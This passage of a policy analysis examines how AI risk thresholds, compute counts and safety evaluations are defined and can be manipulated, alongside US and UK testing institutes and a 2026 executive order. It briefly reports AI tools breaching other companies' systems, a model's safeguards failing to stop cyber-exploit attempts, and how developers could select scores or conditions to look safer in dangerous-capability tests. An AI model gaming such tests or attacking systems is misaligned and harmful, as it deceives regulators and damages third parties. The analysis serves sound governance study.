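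Anthropic made this central to version 3 of its policy. The original policy had promised to stop training more powerful models if Anthropic couldn't make them safe enough. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to *TIME*, it promises to delay development only if the company's leaders think both that Anthropic is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He feared that danger could now grow gradually, with no single moment that would alert people to it.

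Kaplan's argument is sound for a single company. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make weapons, withholding a similar one prevents little additional harm. But when every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. In 2009, the FASB's dissenters gave a similar warning about relaxed accounting rules.

California's law may discourage companies from making ambitious promises, because it requires them to comply with the framework they publish. They must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

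### One test result under seven definitions

Suppose a company recruits 200 people with biology degrees for a laboratory task that safely imitates part of making a known pathogen. One hundred may search the internet but not use AI, and 10 of them succeed. The other 100 also use the company's new model with its safeguards off, and 30 succeed. All the information the model gave participants is in published papers, but it found the right papers for them and corrected their mistakes.

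| Definition | Does the result meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in the three states | Arguable | Whether correcting mistakes is "expert-level" help and whether an attack is likely enough to be "material" |
| "Critical safety incident" in the three states | No | Nobody has been hurt |
| "Catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act | Arguable | Whether help based on public papers is "publicly available" |
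| Systemic risk in the EU code | Yes | The company must assess CBRN risk whatever the result, but sets its own criteria for what is acceptable |
| Anthropic's level | Arguable | Whether 20 more successes in 100 is "significant"; the test also covered only making a weapon, not deploying it |
| OpenAI's "High" level | Probably | Whether the task is close enough to creating a real threat |
| Google DeepMind's "CBRN uplift 1" | Unclear | How much harm the company expects to follow |

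Under the FRONTIER Act's wording, a company could argue that its model poses no catastrophic risk of this kind if a rival's model already gives the same help, because that help is publicly available. The bill's exclusion for public information rules out this argument by disregarding what other AI models provide, but the clause on assistance has no such limit. OpenAI avoids the problem by comparing its models with the tools of 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when rivals release something dangerous.

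To apply its level, Google DeepMind has to turn the test result into expected harm. A simple estimate multiplies the number of people who try each year, the increase in their chance of making the weapon, the chance that they then use it successfully, and the number of people it would kill. With five attempts a year, an increase of 0.2, a 5 per cent chance of successful use and 10,000 deaths, the model adds 500 expected deaths a year. With one attempt every ten years and a 1 per cent chance of successful use, it adds 2. Only the 0.2 comes from the test, and changing the assumptions about attempts and successful use changes the estimate by a factor of 250.

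### What words allow and what numbers lose

With a phrase like "significantly help", the company postpones the hardest decision, what counts as significant, until it has a finished model and knows what a delay would cost. A manager who wants to release the model can leave the policy unchanged and persuade the people who apply it that 20 more successes in 100 aren't significant, and that conversation may leave no public trace. If the policy said "an increase of 20 percentage points", the same manager would have to dispute the test, repeat it or rewrite the policy. A rewrite would at least let outsiders see that the threshold had changed, as they could when California raised its revenue threshold.

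Vague words can also make a company more cautious. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, though it hadn't established that it had. If the threshold were a number, a company whose model scored just below it could have released the model without the extra safeguards and still followed its policy.

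It is also unclear which number to choose. A rule based on percentage points would treat a rise in the success rate from 60 to 80 per cent like a rise from 10 to 30, although the second triples the number of successes. A rule based on ratios would treat a rise from 1 to 3 per cent like one from 10 to 30, although the first adds only 2 successes per 100 attempts and the second adds 20. Neither rule accounts for the type of weapon, and a small increase in the ability to make a contagious pathogen could be worse than a large increase for a poison. A fixed number would also give companies a target to stay just below, as the 90 per cent test did for leases.

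Researchers may not yet know enough to set a good numerical threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposal for federal rules, objected that even CBRN capability lacks agreed evaluation methods. Under the proposal, a federal testing centre would develop these methods later with the companies it measures. The critique also noted that the proposal never defined "severe risk", although several of its duties depended on the term. It cited a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, under which, four years later, the government still hadn't settled which incidents must be reported.

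California has no regular process for improving its definition of catastrophic risk, because the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only which models and developers the law applies to.

### Why the texts can't reveal motives

A change in wording often fits several motives. OpenAI may have dropped persuasion because it thought other rules were better suited to the subject, because it had no good test, or because it expected the subject to cause political trouble. Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion at about the same time and added manipulation, but that does not show which company was right or what either was thinking.

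Anthropic published version 3 in the same week that the Pentagon was pressing it to lift limits on military use of its models. The timing suggests a connection but does not establish one. CNN quoted an unnamed source who said the new version was unrelated to the Pentagon's pressure, and Anthropic's stated reasons, which included competition and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, had been developing for months.

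The accounting record has the same limitation wherever only the texts survive. Comparing the FASB's 1993 draft on stock options with its 1995 standard shows that the board dropped the requirement to expense options, but it does not show Arthur Levitt's part in that decision.

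## Measurement studies: how much the method changes the result

Legal texts and voting records leave motives uncertain, but researchers can measure how much a change of method affects a result. The effect is often large enough to move a model across a threshold, which can give people a reason to fight over the method.

### Counting a single training run

The usual estimate of training compute is

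C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost ten times the EU's threshold but 4 per cent short of California's. Like a lease priced just under the 90 per cent test, it could change sides because of a small change in one figure.

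Even this short formula depends on how P, the number of parameters, is defined. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network. If the example model had 2 trillion parameters but used 400 billion for each token, entering the total would give 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the correct figure. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a draft open for comment that spring, defined P as the active parameters, meaning those used for each token. The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), defines P as all the parameters but offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use all of them for every token.

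Developers may instead multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. Suppose 25,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second ran for 90 days. An average of 50 per cent of peak speed gives a total of 9.6 × 10^25 operations, while 53 per cent gives 1.02 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

The two methods can also differ because chips often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. Repeating the whole prediction step adds two operations per parameter for each token, so the example model's chips would perform 1.28 × 10^26 operations instead of 9.6 × 10^25. The Commission lets developers leave these repeated operations out of the count.

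The Commission also accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. The draft had presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent. The Commission said it widened the margin because compute is hard to estimate precisely, for instance before training ends. That is reasonable, but a developer that used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, could report 8 × 10^24 and still follow the guidelines. Regulators would struggle to notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism in existing compute rules for checking what developers report.

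The choice of examples can also move a threshold. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the draft and final versions of the EU guidelines. The draft would have presumed that a model was "general-purpose" above 10^22 FLOP, while the final version uses 10^23. Both figures were supposed to reflect the compute that developers typically use for a model with a billion parameters. Between the two versions, the Commission dropped several smaller models from its reference list because academic and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. The reason was sensible, but changing the sample raised the threshold tenfold.

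### What belongs in the count

The larger disagreements are about which computations belong to a model. The table adds one activity at a time to the example model. The amounts are hypothetical, and the last column gives the Commission's rule.

| Activity | Extra FLOP | Total if counted | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 2 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^26 | Count |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic data and keeping 1 trillion | 8 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Count, including discarded data |
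| A failed experiment that only taught the staff something | 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^26 | Leave out |
| Training the larger "teacher" model used in distillation | 3 × 10^26 | 3.96 × 10^26 | Leave out |

Each activity would take the model past 10^26 if a regulator counted it.

Synthetic data is text that another model has written. Generating it takes only the prediction step, about two operations per parameter for each token, so a generator with 400 billion active parameters needs 8 × 10^24 operations for 10 trillion tokens. If the developer counted only the tenth of this text that it kept, the total would be 9.68 × 10^25, still below California's threshold. The Commission requires the full amount because the developer had to generate all the samples to find the good ones. But the Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, which developers may be unable to tell from other public data.

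California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning would therefore clearly take the example model over the threshold. The clause doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so the effect of synthetic data would depend on how broadly a court or regulator read "training".

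Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the example model. California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, according to the California State Assembly. The example model is too small to have been covered. But if a covered model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, a company that fine-tuned it with 3.5 × 10^25 would have met the Californian threshold but not the European one, which would be 4 × 10^25. The gap between the two thresholds widens as the original model's training compute grows.

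Failed experiments could affect the count more than anything else. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10 per cent, went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. These figures are rough because Epoch combined reports of OpenAI's total expenses with its own cost estimates for each model. A rule that includes research could give a very different total from one that excludes it, though a full count wouldn't necessarily be ten times higher for every model, since much of the research served several models or none.

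### Seven principles for compute accounting

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles meant to make counts harder to manipulate without discouraging safety work. The Commission's final guidelines follow some of them.

| Principle | EU guidelines |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system | Partly; they leave out teacher models' training, auxiliary models and failed experiments |
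| Leave out resources that were already openly available | Partly; they leave out public synthetic data but count the training of existing weights that the model incorporates |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Partly; they leave out safety testing but count all training that changes the model |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Yes, within 30 per cent |
| Require itemised reports that others can audit | Partly; they expect developers to document their methods and assumptions |
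| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one triggering duties | No; the threshold uses compute alone |
| Update thresholds and counting rules regularly | Partly; the Commission must update the threshold when necessary, with no fixed timetable |

The first principle matters most for distillation. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training the more powerful model it partly learned from. They read the Commission's draft as counting teacher models, but the final guidelines expressly exclude them. The published texts don't show who asked for the change. The Commission may have worried that developers often can't find out how much compute another company used to train a teacher model.

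Counting a teacher model's compute also raises a problem familiar to cost accountants. If one teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and six models learned from it, a regulator could add all of that to each model's count, or a sixth of it (5 × 10^25). Adding the full amount makes more sense if the count is meant to predict ability, because each student learned from the whole teacher. Dividing it makes more sense if the count is meant to measure how much the developer spent on each product.

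The third principle would let a developer exclude training that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests. Under the EU's rule, a developer just below the threshold could take on new legal duties by doing more of this training. But training often improves safety and ability together, so an exemption would give developers a reason to label ordinary work as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require an auditable justification for each exemption.

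The paper's three authors compare estimates of compute with fair value in financial accounting. The comparison is apt because in both cases the party that benefits from a favourable figure usually makes the estimate. The writers of counting rules have interests too. Two of the authors held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and the third worked there. The only published guidelines they found besides the Commission's came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and leave out the training of teacher models.

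The seventh principle is regular updates, because fixed thresholds become outdated. But even an up-to-date threshold for training compute would not cover the compute a model uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold rules and found none that attached a duty to this later compute. Yet it affects the results of capability tests, because a model can often do better if it has longer to reason or several chances to answer.

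### The same questions under different conditions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much test conditions can change a score. Gringras gave six leading models questions from safety benchmarks on social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies of the model. Gringras registered the main plan in advance and scored 60,112 answers.

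Two of the scaffolds lowered the combined safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model and then combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. When it split multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so most copies received an open question.

Gringras then compared the multiple-choice and open-ended formats directly, using five models and identical questions. Removing the answer options raised the safety score on the sycophancy benchmark by 19.6 points and on the bias benchmark by 4.8, but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 9.2. These differences reflect both format and grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones.

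The grading method alone also changed conclusions. Gringras tested replacing the AI judge with a simple program that looks for typical words of refusal. The switch would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Averages hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, the scaffold that splits questions lowered the safety score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. If a regulator required this scaffold, Meta would gain and Anthropic would lose, so both would have a reason to lobby over a detail that few legislators would notice.

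The experiment has limits. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the main model used to build the testing software and one of the models tested, though the finding about the third scaffold held when it was excluded. The benchmarks cover everyday failings, so tests of weapons or cyberattack skills might be more or less sensitive to the test method. It is also easy to mistake what a test measures. Gringras first registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, then realised they tested factual recall and had to add a new benchmark.

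### Allowances, attempts and safeguards

Testers usually cap how many tokens a model may produce, and some models reach the cap while still reasoning, before they answer. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of AI-written text based on curated documents, 42 of 234 first attempts came back empty. With a cap of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, the losses fell to between 1.8 and 5.4 per cent, depending on the experimental condition.

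Suppose 115 of the 192 answers that arrived were correct. The model scores 60 per cent if the tester ignores the empty answers and 49 per cent if the tester marks them wrong. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low cap could therefore make a model look safer than it is. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) found a similar problem in benchmarks for diagnosing software failures. The treatment of failed outputs and the choice of denominator changed the conclusions, and the software gave no error message.

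The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing each task in a hacking test on a single try, and a company's policy requires stronger safeguards if it completes at least half the tasks. With one try per task, the model completes about 10 per cent of them. With ten independent tries, its chance of completing each task at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. That chance is about 47 per cent with six tries, just below the policy's threshold, and 52 per cent with seven, just above it.

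This calculation assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for the model. The same average can hide quite different abilities.

| Chance of success per try | Completed with one try | Completed with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65% |
| 20% on half the tasks, none on the rest | 10% | 45% |
| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 10% | 10% |

Testers have to run the extra attempts because they can't work out the result from a single-try average. They also have to decide how many attempts are realistic. Someone attacking a computer system can often see at once whether an attempt worked and try again with little effort, while someone following faulty laboratory instructions might need weeks and new materials to find out.

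Safeguards also change the result. If a model refuses 80 of 100 dangerous tasks and completes half of the others, it scores 10 per cent. With its safeguards off, it might complete 50 per cent. The lower figure estimates what an ordinary user could get from the model, while the higher one is more relevant if someone has stolen its weights or overcome its refusals. A company that reports only one figure is choosing which of these threats to measure.

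Extra training for a test can also more than double a score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gives the better answer. As the share of Arena data in the training mix rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. This distorts a commercial ranking, because the score no longer reflects general quality. In a test of dangerous capabilities, however, the tester may need to give the model specialised training, since a determined attacker might do the same.

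### Choosing which result to publish

A developer can also raise a published score without changing the test, by running it several times and publishing the best result. Singh and colleagues analysed records of two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models and found that the site let some companies test unreleased versions privately and withhold the scores. They identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and 10 from Google.

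To measure the advantage, they submitted the same model to the Arena twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance easily explains the 17-point gap between the identical entries. But a company that keeps only its best score benefits from chance. If 27 identical models each received a score with that margin of error, the highest would on average be about 21 points too high. Larger gains would require real differences between the versions, in which case part of the winner's lead might be real.

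Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed the site had shown its models too rarely. They couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they showed that Meta could choose among them but not how much it gained by choosing.

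A company wants the highest score on a commercial leaderboard, but it may prefer a low score in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a high one can bring expensive safeguards or delay a release. The Arena study shows how much room a developer has to select scores when it can run a test repeatedly and nobody else sees all the results. The study provides no evidence that companies select low scores in safety tests.

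Even complete scores are hard to interpret without a record of how testers obtained them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that only 61 of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, had a single usable label for the model behind the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about safety tests rarely includes the precise test conditions or shows whether anyone softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

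### Which choices have a technical answer

Some of these choices have answers that a neutral expert could defend. Repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't make a model more capable, so a count meant to predict ability should exclude the repeats. Testers can raise a token cap until almost no answers come back empty. They can compare an automatic grader with human experts on a sample of answers and correct it if the two disagree. There is little scientific reason to hide how many times a developer ran a test. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions.

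Other choices have a technical answer only once someone states what the measure is for. Researchers could test whether compute counts that include teacher models predict a model's ability better than counts that don't. The result would help a legislature that uses compute as a proxy for ability, but not one that mainly wants to spare companies with small budgets. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American compute thresholds were easy to renegotiate because the government had never settled which harm they should prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export rules based on computing power. Within four months it announced it would withdraw them, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations.

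How many attempts an evaluation allows, whether safeguards are on, and how much elicitation it uses all depend on which attackers a society wants to guard against. In one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company promises to match its elicitation effort to the resources "available to actors in threat models". The evaluators found this link clear but wanted the company to specify those resources. A model that is safe when a student with a laptop uses it may be dangerous when a well-funded group does, and experiments can't determine how much protection against such a group is worthwhile.

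Handling uncertainty requires a similar judgement. The EU could apply its threshold to the top of a developer's 30 per cent error range instead of the middle, which would include models with reported compute above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The rules would then cover more of the models that had actually crossed the threshold, but more developers whose models were below it would have to carry out costly assessments. Statisticians can estimate how often each error would occur, but someone has to decide how many unnecessary assessments are acceptable to avoid missing one dangerous model.

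## Observed practice: who tests frontier models and who controls the testers

Developers set the conditions when they test their own models. Outside testers set the conditions for their own tests, but in the United States and Britain they have mostly needed a developer's permission to use a model before its release. Politicians and companies can therefore put pressure on a tester without disputing its method. If politicians dislike a result, the government can cut the tester's budget, replace its director or keep its reports private. A company that fears a result can refuse access.

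### The American and British institutes

The US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some leading developers.

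The institute nearly lost many of its staff in early 2025. Axios reported in *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that the Trump administration had included it in mass firings of recently hired employees. Most of its staff were recent hires. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed the institute's escape at the time to objections in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skills. No rule protected the institute, but it had allies, as the FASB did in 2004.

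Elon Musk led the cost-cutting campaign that threatened the institute, while his company xAI signed an agreement to work with it. FASB members may not keep ties to companies that follow the board's standards, but nothing stopped Musk from influencing the budget of the office that would test xAI's models.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. Testing continued, and by May 2026 the centre's joint testing group had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But one administration created the institute and another changed its purpose, both without a vote in Congress, so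 a later administration could change it again.

Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not bias or free speech. The institute is part of a government department, has no power to block a release, and gets early access to models because companies agree to provide it. Its legal basis is therefore little stronger than CAISI's.

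CAISI, the American centre, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, plans to spend 35 times as much as CAISI in 2027. The PCAOB has far more firms to inspect, but CAISI has to keep up with companies that spend billions of dollars on computing.

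### Directors removed and reports withheld

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported only that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

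A rule against ties to any company under test would be defensible. But if the Post is right, the White House objected to a past job at one company, Anthropic, with which the administration was in open conflict. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

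Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios without giving a reason, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head and still held both jobs in November.

The terms of access also became harder to follow. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the President's AI plan, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The announcement described checks for cyberattack vulnerabilities, military misuse and other national security flaws. The Commerce Department later took the announcement page down, according to The Next Web's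 *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The sources linked the pause to fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reasonable reason to withhold the details of a test, since a list of software flaws that a model found would help attackers, but a weaker reason to withhold the overall result.

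Politicians from both parties objected. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued in his letter, released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick in August to complain that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own plan had called for it to study them and publish where appropriate.

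The pause had at least one exception. In July CAISI and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. One report does not establish a policy, but it shows that the government could publish a worrying result about cyberattacks when it wanted to. If it keeps publishing such results only for foreign models, customers will learn about the weaknesses of American developers' competitors but not those of American models.

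### The order of June 2026

The executive order behind the pause followed the April release of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was alarmingly good at finding serious flaws in software. The White House invited technology executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump had said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead. He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

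One of the few changes from the May draft shortened the time the government could have a model before the developer released it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The draft would have allowed up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

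Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public in December. The government could have had the model from 3 July under the May draft, but can have it only from 1 September under the signed order. The 14-day period that some companies wanted would have delayed access until 17 September. This is better evidence of lobbying over a technical term than the state laws offer, because the industry's preferred figure is known and the final figure is closer to it than the draft's was. It doesn't show who persuaded the President, or whether he would have shortened the period anyway.

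The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves its central term, "covered frontier model", undefined. The term applies to models that pass a threshold on a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, sets the threshold after consulting several other officials. Because the test covers only hacking, the order would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws.

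The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, helps design the scheme, but the order does not name it among the offices that make the decision on the threshold. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that CAISI also had no announced role in Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse that coordinates security reviews and manages access to some advanced models.

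The advantage of a secret threshold over the lease test and the compute thresholds is that a company can't easily aim just below it. But the order lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered. A developer that submits three versions and learns that only the strongest is covered knows that the threshold lies between that version and the next strongest. Large developers could therefore work out roughly where the threshold is, while the public couldn't tell whether the NSA had moved it.

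The NSA has technical skill but also a possible conflict of interest, because it helps judge how dangerous a model is while the national security side of government, to which it belongs, wants to use it. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order gives an intelligence agency the lead role in evaluating commercial AI. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

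The three arrangements divide control as follows.

| | CAISI's agreements | Britain's AI Security Institute | Review under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the tests | CAISI, under the Commerce Secretary's directives | The institute, within priorities that ministers set | A group of agencies, with the NSA setting the threshold |
| Who pays | The federal government, $10 million a year | The British government, roughly $80 million a year | The agencies, from existing budgets |
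| Who sees the results | The government and the developer; the public only sometimes | The government and the developer; the public sometimes | The government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Who can stop the work | The administration, or a developer that withdraws | Ministers, or a developer that withdraws | The President, or a developer that declines to take part |

The administration finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had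 still not published the framework as of 10 September. The companies could therefore discuss the framework with officials at a White House meeting while the public could not read it, whereas an accounting board has to publish its draft, its reasons and its final rule.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sol

Under the June order, the review section can't be read as authorising compulsory licensing, but a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers the same month. It told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's strongest models, according to Straight Arrow News, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both. Blocking only foreign users may have been impractical, since an online service can't easily establish every customer's nationality.

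The stated reason for the controls was national security, particularly the models' offensive cyber capabilities. The department lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both its earlier safeguards and its new ones, so the company had evidently changed its safeguards in the meantime. The government may have lifted the controls because the new safeguards worked, or because it decided its first reaction had been too strong.

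Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that the demands were excessive compared with the safety problems officials had identified. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the tests found. The breaches both companies disclosed at the end of July lend some support to officials' general worry about hacking, but they don't show that these demands were proportionate.

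Officials probably had no finished threshold to apply in June, because the order gave the agencies until 1 August to develop one. Officials were also still arguing about who was in charge. Axios, in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), described a clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

Without a published standard, Anthropic could not show whether the government had treated it like its competitors, though its dispute with the Pentagon gave it reason to wonder. OpenAI also had to make changes, which counts against the idea that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. But the demands on the two companies differed, and their models may have differed too, so the comparison can't establish whether the government treated them alike.

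These measures also made the review less voluntary, because a developer that refuses to share a model now knows that the Commerce Department can restrict the model anyway. Ropes & Gray had warned that the order's review periods could harden into expectations that companies can't safely ignore. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic would affect companies' compliance with the order. It also said the review could miss a dangerous model, for example if the definition is narrow, the review is short or a major developer refuses to take part.

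### A self-regulator for AI

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more predictable system modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under SEC supervision. Under Hassabis's plan, independent technical experts would review AI models for a standards body that the federal government oversees. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on test protocols for areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and the AI industry would pay for its staff and computing.

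The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX, who often disagree, all praised the idea, with good reason. Industry money could pay for experts whom a $10 million centre can't afford, and fixed protocols would let companies plan a release without fearing a sudden order. But Hassabis was also proposing a tester for his own company's models, and the companies that paid for it would have an interest in what its protocols required.

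The fee would have to be compulsory, like the one that supports the FASB, or a developer could threaten to stop paying.

Bessent helped draw up a similar plan, which would have created an independent regulator reporting to the SEC. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, it was meant to satisfy both Wall Street, which wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and Silicon Valley, which was tired of inconsistent demands. Both industries would have helped set the standards.

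Giving banks a role could avoid a problem seen in accounting, where investors seldom write to the standard-setter because each has little at stake. A large bank could lose a lot of money to hackers, so it would take part without prompting and would often want stricter tests than developers do. No comparable group would represent the people an engineered disease might kill, so biological tests might get less attention.

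FINRA is a less independent model than the FASB because it needs the SEC's approval to change its rules, while the FASB can issue a standard without it. An AI regulator modeled on FINRA would therefore depend heavily on SEC commissioners, whom the President can probably dismiss at will after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The SEC also has little experience testing software for weapons risks, and in July neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet sold shares to the public. Bloomberg reported that the SEC's exact role, the regulator's funding and the kind of tests it would run were still unclear.

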